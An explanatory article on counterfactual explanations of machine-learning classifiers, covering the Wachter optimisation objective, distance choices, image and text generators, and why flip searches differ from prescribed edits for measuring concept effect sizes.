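# Counterfactual explanations of neural networks: meaningful input edits, what they show about a model, and why they seldom yield effect sizes

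## What a counterfactual explanation of a model is

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by describing how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different. People use such explanations mostly on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on hundreds to billions of numerical weights, far too many to understand by reading them. The explanation compares the input the model received with an altered version that leads to another output, without referring to the weights.

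Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with a yearly income of 45,000. A clerk changes only the income on the form, to 50,000, and runs the model again, and the model approves the loan. The altered form is a counterfactual, and the statement "With an income of 50,000 you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal.

The bank's model is a classifier, meaning that it sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers compute a score, which can often be read as a probability (here, the probability that the applicant will repay), and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the extra 5,000 lifts the score from 0.48 to 0.51. The decision flips, although the probability has risen by only three percentage points. Another applicant might go from 0.10 to 0.40 with the same raise and still be refused.

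The word "counterfactual" is used in two ways, which causes some confusion. In causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of treatments and policies, it usually refers to the outcome that did not happen, such as how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. In research on explaining models, it refers to the altered input. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) treats both as if-then statements whose "if" part is untrue. Statisticians choose the "if" (no drug) and try to estimate the "then", whereas people who explain models usually fix the "then" (loan approved) and look for an "if" that brings it about.

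### From possible worlds to loan decisions

Philosophers puzzled over counterfactual statements long before anyone applied them to software. "If she had dropped the glass, it would have broken" seems true, yet no actual event makes it true, since she never dropped it. In 1973, David Lewis proposed considering the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she drops the glass, and asking whether it breaks there. Worlds in which a wizard has made the glass indestructible don't count, because they differ from ours more than necessary. William Todd and Robert Stalnaker had given versions of the same account in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes it as arguably the most popular analysis among philosophers.

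The account leaves open what makes one world more similar than another, and the truth of a counterfactual can depend on the answer. In an example of W. V. Quine's, Caesar is in charge during the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we hold his brutality fixed, and catapults if we hold his choice of weapons fixed.

In machine learning, the idea first appeared in online advertising. Companies did not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so classifiers screened web pages, and staff had to explain to customers why a page had been blocked. In 2014 Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defined an explanation as a set of words whose deletion changes the page's class, when deleting only some of them would not. For one page classified as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome"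 makes sense here because adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age. Explanations often contained about a dozen words, out of vocabularies of tens of thousands or more.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to tables of data, where values can go up as well as down, and gave it the form that most later work follows. They were partly responding to a debate among European lawyers over whether the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that someone refused a loan has little use for the model's internal logic. That person wants to understand the decision, contest it if it is wrong, and know what to change next time, and a counterfactual can help with all three without forcing the company to reveal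 its algorithm. They translated Lewis's closest possible world into the smallest change to the applicant's data that yields a different score, with everything else held constant.

The courts have since moved closer to this view. In a February 2025 ruling on a credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. It also held that providing only the algorithm would not be intelligible enough.

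### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues turn the search for the closest world into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input (the form with 45,000 on it), $x'$ is a candidate altered input, $f(x')$ is the model's output on that candidate, and $y'$ is the desired output. The squared term penalizes the difference between the model's output and $y'$, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the altered input and the original. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term relative to that distance. In practice, one solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

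Searching for a counterfactual is close to ordinary training, except that it adjusts the input while keeping the weights fixed. The same optimisers work for both. Because the search can get stuck in a local optimum, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations of the same decision.

Variations on this objective are still the usual way to produce counterfactual explanations, according to *Counterfactual Training* (2026). Many put $\lambda$ in front of the distance instead of the penalty, so a large $\lambda$ keeps the counterfactual near the original, the reverse of its effect above.

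The formula has no content until someone chooses $d$, and the choice matters more than one might expect. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One white student with a below-average prediction received these answers:

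| How the distance measures a change | Grade-point average | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (original data) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each variable's standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each variable's median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Under the unscaled distance, an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 is the nearer option because grades span a few points and exam scores span dozens. Even an impossible leap in grades therefore adds less distance than an ordinary improvement in the exam. The last distance corrects this by dividing each change by the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a variable's values and their median, so that a variable which differs a lot between students can change more while adding the same distance. Summing absolute differences also tends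 to leave most variables unchanged, and a person can take in a change to one variable more easily than small changes to all of them. The rows share the same model and prediction and differ only in their notion of similarity, as in the Caesar example.

The experiment also revealed a bias. For both black students in the sample, the counterfactuals changed the student's race to white, which Wachter and colleagues take as evidence that the prediction for those students depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

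### Why images and text need a generator

In the law-school data, race is coded as 0 or 1, but the first searches for counterfactuals returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0, which are not valid codes. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by restricting the variable to its permitted values. A few such rules are enough for tabular data, but no comparable list exists for photographs.

Each column of a loan form means something by itself, but a single pixel does not. A colour photograph 224 pixels on each side consists of about 150,000 numbers, none of which individually represents a feature such as a dog's fur colour or a person's eyeglasses. Applying the formula directly to the pixels usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different output from the classifier. Such an image satisfies the formula without explaining the output in terms a person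 could recognise. Wachter and colleagues attributed the problem to altered images that lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations for images.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the geometric reason in *LeapFactual*. Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so they occupy something like a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. The smallest edit that changes the model's output tends to move the image off this sheet, and putting more weight on closeness to the original image makes this more likely.

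The changes therefore have to be made to concepts, meaning properties of an input that a person can name. This requires a generator, a model that produces images or text and is separate from the model being explained. An image generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. One adjusts the latent vector rather than the pixels, generates a picture from it, and passes the picture to the classifier. If the generator is good, every candidate looks like a real image. Cao and colleagues call generators the standard approach. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2024 survey by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, treats one family of generators, diffusion models, as the state of the art. A diffusion model has learned to remove noise from images, and it can edit a picture by adding noise and then removing it step by step, with some guidance towards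 the desired result.

A generator can also add things to an input, which helps explain why a classifier did not find something. If a classifier found a tumour in a scan, one can explain why by covering parts of the image until the finding disappears. If it found no tumour, there is nothing to cover, so *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses newly constructed images. Martens and Provost had earlier found the same problem with web pages, where deleting words could show why a page was classified as adult content but not why a page wasn't.

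A meaningful edit to a text can be as small as one word. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that marks "I loved the movie" as positive and "I hated the movie" as negative. But a word cannot change by a small amount, as an income can. It can only be swapped for another, and many swaps produce sentences nobody would write. Language models also process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a fragment often means no more than a pixel does. In addition, many concepts are spread over a text. An applicant's gender may show in a first name, a pronoun and the name of a hockey team, so editing only the first name leaves a CV that contradicts itself. For text, the generator is usually another language model, which rewrites the passage.

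### Effects on the model and effects in the world

When the clerk typed 50,000 into the form, the clerk performed an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside to a chosen value, whatever it would otherwise have been. Comparing applicants who earn 50,000 with applicants who earn 45,000 is not an intervention, and the better-paid group may also be older and own more houses. If the model relies on home ownership and does not use income, high earners will still get higher scores on average, so income will look influential because of confounding. Changing only the income entry exposes the confounding, because the score does not move.

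An individual effect is the change in a model's output on one input when one concept changes. The average effect, which statisticians call the average treatment effect, is the mean of the individual effects over a stated population of inputs. In medicine nobody can observe an individual effect directly, because a patient either took the drug or did not, so researchers have to compare groups and make assumptions about how the groups differ. With a model, one can run both versions of the input and subtract one output from the other. The difference is the exact individual effect, provided that the model always gives the same output for the same input and that the edit changed the intended concept and nothing else. Meeting the second condition takes no effort on a loan form, but it is most of the difficulty with a photograph.

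A counterfactual explanation describes changes in the model's output, which may differ from changes in the real outcome. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) notes that a prediction is always an effect of the input, whereas the true outcome may be a cause of the input or share a cause with it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital model that predicts from symptoms whether a visitor has Covid. Taking cough drops may change the prediction for a visitor, but it doesn't affect whether they are infected.

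*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses "gaming" for changes that shift the prediction but not the outcome, and "improvement" for changes that make the outcome itself better. A counterfactual explanation can lead to either. König and colleagues point out that if a bank promised approval to everyone who followed its advice, and the advice amounted to gaming, the bank would be committed to wrong decisions. Changing one input in the real world can also change others. An applicant who reaches 50,000 by changing jobs also resets the length of employment on the form, which may make the model less likely to approve the application.

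This limitation is serious for someone who wants advice, but much less so for someone who wants to understand the model, because the model's errors are part of what they want to understand. Wachter and colleagues compare the model to a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he had not been a Capricorn, she would not have trusted him" correctly explains her trust, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty.

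## Choosing between finding a change that flips the output and measuring a concept's effect

Researchers use flip searches and prescribed edits to answer different questions about a model. Suppose a classifier labels photographs of faces "young" or "old", and it labels one woman young. A flip search shows what could change that label by looking for any small, realistic change to her photograph that makes the classifier label her old. The change might be grey hair, wrinkles, or a bit of both. A prescribed edit measures how much a particular feature, such as grey hair, affects the classifier's output. The researcher chooses grey hair beforehand, gives it to everyone in a set of photographs, and records how the output changes, including cases where it hardly changes.

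Researchers used prescribed edits to study people before they used them to study neural networks. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) starts from a well-known hiring experiment. Faculty at US universities received identical applications for a lab manager job, except that the applicant was called John in some and Jennifer in others, and they favoured John. The experimenters chose the name change in advance instead of searching for a change that would have got Jennifer hired, so the result would have been informative even if the name had made no difference.

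The two questions match Shmueli and colleagues' contrast between looking for an "if" and estimating a "then". They add that the "if" belongs to a single case, while the "then" is usually an average over a sample. In recruitment, a researcher might use causal inference to estimate whether race affects the chance of getting an interview. One applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that mentioning Python and AI on the CV would have turned the rejection into an invitation. People judge the quality of an estimated effect by its standard error or confidence interval, and that of a counterfactual explanation by whether the change is feasible, small and short enough to take in.

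### Why the size of a flip is not an effect size

It is tempting to run a flip search on many images, note how far the output moved on each, and call the average the effect of whatever changed. Suppose a classifier gives three photographs probabilities of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.99 of showing a young person, and labels anything above 0.5 young. A flip search that stops when the probability reaches 0.49 produces these falls:

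$$0.55-0.49=0.06,\qquad 0.80-0.49=0.31,\qquad 0.99-0.49=0.50$$

The average is 0.29. But because the stopping rule fixes the endpoint, any classifier that started from the same three probabilities would have given the same figures, whether the search had changed the hair, the wrinkles or the background. Similarly, in a study of only dieters who stop at 80 kilos, those who began at 85 have lost 5 and those who began at 100 have lost 20. These losses depend only on starting weight, so they don't measure the diet's effect.

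Suppose a prescribed edit, turning the hair grey and changing nothing else, lowers the log-odds of "young" by 1 in every photograph. The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Many classifiers compute the log-odds first and convert them to a probability at the end. Lowering the log-odds by 1 divides the odds by $e$, about 2.72. The second photograph starts at a probability of 0.80, so its odds fall from 0.80/0.20 = 4 to 4/2.72 = 1.47. Its new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds, which is 1.47/2.47 = 0.60.

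| Starting probability | Fall in the flip search | Odds before the prescribed edit | Odds after | Probability after | Fall under the prescribed edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.06 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 4.00 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 99.00 | 36.42 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.29 | | | | 0.15 |

The two columns of falls rank the photographs in opposite orders. Grey hair moves the probability most where the classifier was least sure, and it changes the label of only the first photograph. In log-odds, the prescribed edit has an effect of exactly 1 on each photograph, but the flip search gives 0.24, 1.43 and 4.64, which still reflect only the starting points.

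The mean of 0.15 is the average effect for these three photographs only. If the first two had resembled the third, the same classifier and edit would have given a mean of 0.02. An average effect therefore needs a stated population and scale.

The flip search is still useful for finding what would change a decision. The second photograph lost 20 percentage points but kept its label, so a large effect can leave the decision unchanged. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes this criticism of methods such as SHAP, which divides a model's score among the input features. It shows that a feature can have a large importance weight for a prediction without affecting the decision. A refused applicant who learns that income has a large weight still doesn't know whether more income would have changed the decision.

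Researchers can also apply a prescribed edit to many inputs and count how often the output flips, which measures the edit's effect on decisions rather than on scores. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, did this for a classifier that labels people young or old, using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They took 1,505 test photographs of people without grey hair whom the classifier had labelled young, and used an image generator to turn the hair grey. The label changed in 31.8% of cases. Adding glasses changed it in 0.2%, and removing makeup in none. The grey-haired images were of poorer quality than the others, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to some of the flips.

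The population matters here as much as in the invented example. Grey hair flipped the label for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women, and the overall figure is closer to the women's because the sample contained 986 women and 519 men. With equal numbers, it would have been about 38%. The share of flips also depends on the threshold. An edit that lowers every probability by three points flips only the photographs that scored less than three points above the threshold, so glasses could still have a small effect on every score even though they flipped only 0.2% of the labels.

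Even when the edit is prescribed, researchers must decide what else to hold fixed. Bjøru and colleagues considered young women without makeup whom a second classifier had labelled unattractive. Adding makeup while holding the other named concepts fixed changed the label with a probability of 0.353. Makeup can also make a nose look more pointed or eyebrows more arched, and when the researchers let those concepts change as their causal model predicted, the probability rose to 0.410. Both probabilities measure how much makeup matters, but only the second includes its effect through those other concepts.

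### What a flip search leaves out

The stopping rule is one obstacle to estimating effect sizes from flips. Another is that the search can make a different change to each input. It may turn one person's hair grey, give the next person wrinkles and thin a third person's eyebrows. Averaging over these changes is like averaging the results of a trial in which every patient took a different drug. Even a single photograph usually has several valid counterfactuals, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, and which one the search finds can depend on random noise in the generator.

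A single edit that flips the output also often changes several concepts at once. Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a defendant who learns that being over 30 and white would have changed a risk assessment from high to low. This suggests that the algorithm responds to race, but age might account for nearly all of the change, or both changes might have been needed. The problem is worse with images, because the search returns a second picture without listing what changed, and a person has to compare the two and name the differences.

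A flip search keeps only the edits that changed the output, so it selects on the outcome. Suppose a search flips 100 photographs and darkens the hair in 60 of them. The 60% is the share of flips that involved darker hair. To learn how often darker hair produces a flip, one has to darken the hair in all 100 photographs and change nothing else. Perhaps only 10 will flip, because in the other 50 of those 60, the search had also changed something with a larger effect. A flip search can also miss an effect. Adding glasses may lower every score by ten points and still appear in none of the 100 flips, if other edits, such as darkening the hair, always crossed the threshold with a smaller change.

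The results also leave out inputs for which the search found no flip. If the search can only make limited changes, it will fail more often on photographs the classifier initially scores at 0.99 than on those it scores at 0.55, so the successful flips over-represent photographs the classifier was already unsure about. Applying the prescribed edit to every photograph avoids this problem, because a photograph on which grey hair has no effect counts as zero in the average.

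These differences make the scores reported for new methods easy to misread. Papers on flip search commonly report a flip rate, which is the share of inputs for which the search succeeded, along with measures of realism, closeness to the original and the number of changes. These scores measure how good the explanations are. A better search could raise the flip rate from 70% to 95% of photographs without any change in the classifier. An effect describes how the classifier responds to a particular edit in a particular population, and zero is a valid result. Adding glasses to the CelebA photographs failed to flip the output 99.8% of the time, which would count as failure in a flip search but is a finding about the classifier when the edit is prescribed. Shukla complains that even the grading of explanations in computer vision often relies on ad hoc notions of plausibility.

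### Adding up many flips

A single flip shows little about a model's general behaviour, so several groups have tried to learn more by combining many flips. The simplest way is to count how often each feature changes. In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa to predict whether an accident was severe. They drew 200 severe accidents, generated ten counterfactuals for each in which the prediction became "minor", and counted the changes to each feature. The driver's experience changed most often, with an average frequency of 0.34, followed by the cause of the accident (0.33) and the type of junction (0.29). The road surface changed least often (0.10).

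These figures are the shares of flips that involved each feature, like the 60% for darker hair. They also depend on the search rules. Keshtmand and colleagues did not let the search change a driver's age or sex, so both would have had a frequency of zero even if the model relied on them heavily. For numerical features, they counted a change only if it exceeded a minimum size, and raising the minimum lowered the frequencies. In a second experiment, on loans, the applicant's credit score changed in 76% of counterfactuals, though some of those changes were small.

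The frequencies vary widely between accidents. The standard deviation for driving experience was 0.24, against a mean of 0.34. Keshtmand and colleagues therefore repeated the count for groups of five similar accidents. The frequencies in a group of very experienced drivers correlated with the overall frequencies at only 0.35, and those in a group of novices correlated at 0.50.

The results for experienced drivers also show how easily a count of flips can be read as evidence of cause. In 42% of their counterfactuals the driver became less experienced, which could suggest that less experience makes accidents milder. Keshtmand and colleagues offer overconfidence as a possible reason and raise the idea of retesting drivers some years after they get their licence, though they want domain experts involved before anyone draws firm conclusions. It would be natural to doubt even the inference that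 less experience makes accidents milder.

The same counterfactuals changed the type of collision in half of cases and the type of junction in 44%, so the lower experience may have contributed little to the flips, even inside the model.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, propose a global score for images. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, starts from the latent vector of a photograph and adjusts it step by step until the classifier's output reaches a target, which is 0.25 if the output began above 0.5 and 0.75 if it began below. To put names to the differences, they train a separate detector $g_a$ for each labelled concept $a$, such as lipstick or a big nose, and compare its output on the original $x_i$ and the counterfactual $x_i'$. For yes-or-no concepts, the global score is

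$$\psi_a=\sum_i s_i\,\bigl[g_a(x_i')-g_a(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the search was pushing the classifier's output up and −1 if it was pushing it down. They averaged this over 100 CelebA photographs. For a classifier of gender, the five concepts with the largest scores were lipstick, heavy makeup, facial hair, arched eyebrows and wavy hair.

The classifier's output enters this formula only through the sign $s_i$. The score therefore estimates how much of a concept the search adds or removes on its way to a fixed target, whereas an effect is how far the output moves when the concept changes. The two are related, and a simplified case shows how. Suppose each concept $j$ has its own latent coordinate, one unit of the concept raises the classifier's log-odds by $\beta_j$, and one unit of movement along the coordinate changes the concept by $r_j$ units. A plain gradient search moves each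 coordinate in proportion to $\beta_j r_j$, and that movement changes the concept by a further factor of $r_j$:

$$\Delta c_j \;\propto\; \beta_j\, r_j^{2}$$

The score depends on the effect $\beta_j$, but also on the square of $r_j$, which is a property of the generator. Two concepts with identical effects will get scores in a ratio of 1 to 4 if the generator changes one of them twice as readily as the other. The total distance also depends on the model's output for the original photograph. An output of 0.99 has to fall by 0.74 to reach the target and an output of 0.55 by only 0.30, so confident cases tend to contribute more to the sum.

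In a real generator, concepts do not have separate coordinates. Lipstick and heavy makeup tend to change together, so a concept that the classifier ignores can score high because it changes along with one the classifier uses. Concepts without labels get no score. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's counterfactuals for the gender classifier, the hair became visibly shorter, but CelebA has no label for hair length. They think wavy hair ranked in the top five because it was the closest labeled concept.

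The scores are more useful for identifying concepts that might affect the output. When Goldwasser and Hooker applied them to counterfactuals for a simpler classifier of youth, lipstick, makeup and facial hair all ranked among the top five, and they concluded that this classifier had conflated age with gender. To measure the effect of facial hair, a researcher could then specify the edit, adding or removing facial hair alone, and record every change in the output.

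Restricting a flip search can also bring it closer to a prescribed edit. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) allow only one feature to change and count how often that is enough for a flip, to measure how necessary the feature's value was to the original output. They also fix that feature and let everything else vary. If flips become rare, the fixed value was nearly sufficient for the output. These restrictions remove the doubt about which feature caused the flip, but the result still measures how often the output crosses the threshold, not how far it moves.

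A class may have no global necessary reason, which *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines as a combination of feature values that distinguishes the class from all others. The paper gives examples in which every combination also occurs in a case with a different class. A ranking averaged over many flips will still have a top entry even when no such reason exists.

### How common effect sizes are

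For work with text, Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call the two approaches contrastive examples and concept counterfactuals. Contrastive examples are usually minimal edits that change a prediction, while concept counterfactuals show how a concept affects the output. Concept counterfactuals can yield a score for one text or an average effect over a dataset.

Their survey also comes closest to counting how often people use each approach. They had a language model sort 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024 on interpreting language-processing systems, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. Only 51 papers used counterfactuals as their main approach. Methods based on causal inference made up 5.2% of the papers within the field of language processing and 1.9% of those outside it. About 2% of papers explained outputs in terms of concepts.

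These figures show that measuring the effects of concepts is rare, but they exclude images and do not separate counterfactual papers that report effect sizes from those that only show examples. The claim that counterfactuals are used mostly for qualitative explanation therefore rests on a pattern in the literature rather than a measured proportion. There are exceptions, including the grey-hair experiment by Bjøru and colleagues.

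## Editing images so that a classifier changes its answer

Finding an edit to a photograph that changes a classifier's answer requires a source of realistic image content and a way to find which changes affect the classifier's output. Some methods use only the outputs, which anyone who can submit images can collect. Most also use the gradient, which is computed from the classifier's weights and gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change would move the output. A few methods also replace values inside the network.

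### Swapping regions between two photographs

The simplest source of realistic material is another photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take one photograph that the classifier assigns to one class, such as a crested auklet, and another that it assigns to a different class, such as a red-faced cormorant. They then search for the smallest number of regions that will change the classifier's answer when copied from the second photograph into the first. For this pair, the search selected the beak.

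The copying happens inside the classifier. A network of this type first turns a photograph into a coarse grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing one part of the picture, and then computes the class from the grid. The bird classifier's grid had 7 × 7 cells with 512 numbers each. If $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the grids of the two photographs, the edited grid is

$$f(I^*)=(1-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I')$$

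Here $a$ contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for the others, $P$ rearranges the second grid so that any of its cells can go anywhere in the first, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. The search tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that most raises the log-probability of "cormorant", and repeats until the predicted class changes. Changing the class took an average of 5.3 swaps between similar species and 7.4 between species chosen at random. The search requires access to the classifier's internal values but not to its gradient.

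Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted regions help people learn to tell bird species apart. Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning took part in about 160 short sessions, each with two species, nine training photographs and five test photographs. Test accuracy was 71.1% when students who answered wrongly during training learned only that the answer was wrong. It was 74.3% when they also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image most important to the output, and 78.8% when they instead saw the matching regions that the swap had found in the two birds.

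The evidence for a benefit is weak. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over heatmaps only at 51%, while researchers usually require 95%. In a smaller study, nine people without a background in machine learning got 61.7% correct without explanations and 72.4% with them. Both studies measured how well people learned to tell the birds apart, not how well they understood the classifier. Seeing a beak that distinguishes two species would help a student even if the classifier had relied on something else.

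Another weakness of region swapping as an explanation of the classifier is that the classifier never receives an edited photograph, because the swap takes place in its internal grid. The composite pictures in the paper are illustrations, and some are odd, such as one in which the other bird's long legs replace the head. The second photograph also limits the search, which can only try the features visible in that photograph, in the pose shown there.

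### Training a generator with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which generates new images instead of borrowing from existing ones. It uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) in which an image generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Some of StyleGAN2's internal numbers are called "style coordinates", and changing one often alters a single recognisable feature, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

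An ordinary GAN may be unable to draw the features a classifier responds to. When the researchers trained one on photographs of retinas, it produced only healthy-looking retinas, which are useless for explaining a classifier that detects disease. StylEx therefore makes the classifier part of the generator's training. An encoder compresses a photograph $x$ into a latent vector, StylEx appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to it, and the generator redraws the photograph as $x'$. The training rewards realism and resemblance to the original, and adds a classifier loss:

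$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}=D_{KL}\bigl[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr]$$

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the original and redrawn images. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ. If the redrawn retina lacks a lesion that the classifier had responded to, the loss rises, and training adjusts the generator to draw the lesion. The generator also receives the classifier's output, $C(x)$, as an input (conditioning), which ties the style coordinates to that output.

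After training, StylEx searches for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's score for a target class. It takes images outside that class, shifts each coordinate up and down in every image, and records how much the score changes. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images whose scores it changed strongly, and repeats the search on the rest. People then look at examples and name what each coordinate does. In a user study, people who had seen two examples of a coordinate recognised it again 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Everyone who described the top coordinate for an age classifier used the word "glasses".

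The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose predicted class flipped when the researchers changed up to ten coordinates, for an ordinary GAN and for one trained with the classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary GAN | Trained with the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
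| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The special training makes a large difference when the classifier depends on small details but almost none for faces, presumably because any good face generator can already draw glasses and wrinkles.

StylEx's search resembles a prescribed edit, because it applies the same shift to many images and averages the change in the classifier's output, whether or not the class flips. *Explaining in Style* notes that this average may be viewed as an estimate of an average causal effect. But, as with Goldwasser and Hooker's scores, its size depends partly on how readily the generator changes each feature. The averages are also taken over different sets of images, because each round leaves out those for which earlier coordinates had already shifted the output.

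The main drawback is that each new classifier needs its own GAN, and the classifier loss requires the classifier's gradient during training, although the later search uses only the classifier's outputs. GANs are also often unstable to train. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives this instability as a reason why researchers moved to diffusion models.

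### A diffusion edit, step by step

Training a diffusion model doesn't require a classifier, so one diffusion model can help explain many classifiers. During editing, the classifier's gradient pushes each denoising step towards the desired class, a method called classifier guidance.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole procedure. Suppose a photograph shows an unsmiling face and the aim is to make the classifier answer "smiling".

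1. **Add noise.** The diffusion model has 200 noise levels, and the edit starts at level 60. The noisy image at level $t$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the level rises. At level 60, much of the face's structure survives, but details such as the shape of the mouth are open to change.

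2. **Compute the push.** The classifier learned from clean photographs, so it needs a clean version of the current image. At the start this is the original photograph. MaskDiME computes the gradient of a loss with three parts: how far the classifier is from answering "smiling", how different the image looks from the original, and how much its pixels differ. This is the objective of Wachter and colleagues again, with a penalty for the wrong output and a distance.

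3. **Remove a little noise.** The diffusion model proposes an image at level 59, and the gradient shifts the proposal towards a smile.

4. **Restore the unaffected regions.** MaskDiME finds the 5% of pixels where the classification gradient is strongest, which for this task lie mostly around the mouth, and widens the area slightly. Outside it, the original photograph, with noise added to level 59, replaces the proposal.

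5. **Estimate the clean image.** The model's guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, gives a new clean version by rearranging the first formula:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A smaller mask then restores the original pixels in most of this estimate too.

6. **Repeat** steps 2 to 5 down to level 0. If the classifier still answers "not smiling", start again with more weight on the classification part of the loss.

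The estimate in step 5 is fast but rough. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.50, $\bar\alpha_t$ of 0.64 and noise of 1.0, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the model predicts 0.9 for the noise, the estimated brightness is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575. At higher noise levels, the same prediction error makes the estimated brightness less accurate.

Guo and colleagues measured what each part contributes on CelebA photographs. They report the flip rate and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a standard network and compares the average and spread of their features. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the sets match on this measure. With the rough estimate and neither masks nor stronger guidance, only 55.2% of the images flipped and the FID was 95.8. Making the guidance eight times stronger flipped all of them, but left visible flaws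 and an FID of 15.9. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.2, and recomputing the mask at every step lowered it to 0.7.

Flip rate and FID can both be good even when the explanation is poor. FID here compares the edited photographs with the originals, so leaving most pixels alone improves it. A method that produced only adversarial examples would score almost perfectly on both.

### Getting a usable gradient from noisy images

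The first diffusion methods differ mainly in how they handle classifiers that do not work on noisy images. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2022, denoises to a clean image at every step to compute the gradient. Starting from level 60 takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, consistent with the figure of about 1,800 that Oueslati and colleagues give. The clean images are better than a one-step estimate, but the method is slow and does not confine its edits to one part of the picture.

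DVCE, by Augustin and colleagues (2022), needs only one pass. It stabilizes the classifier's gradient with the gradient of a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. However, the second classifier may determine the edit. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, by Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, reports that the images hardly changed when DVCE was run with the second classifier alone, without the classifier it was supposed to explain. A counterfactual made this way may therefore change the answer of the classifier being explained, yet show which features the second classifier associates with the class.

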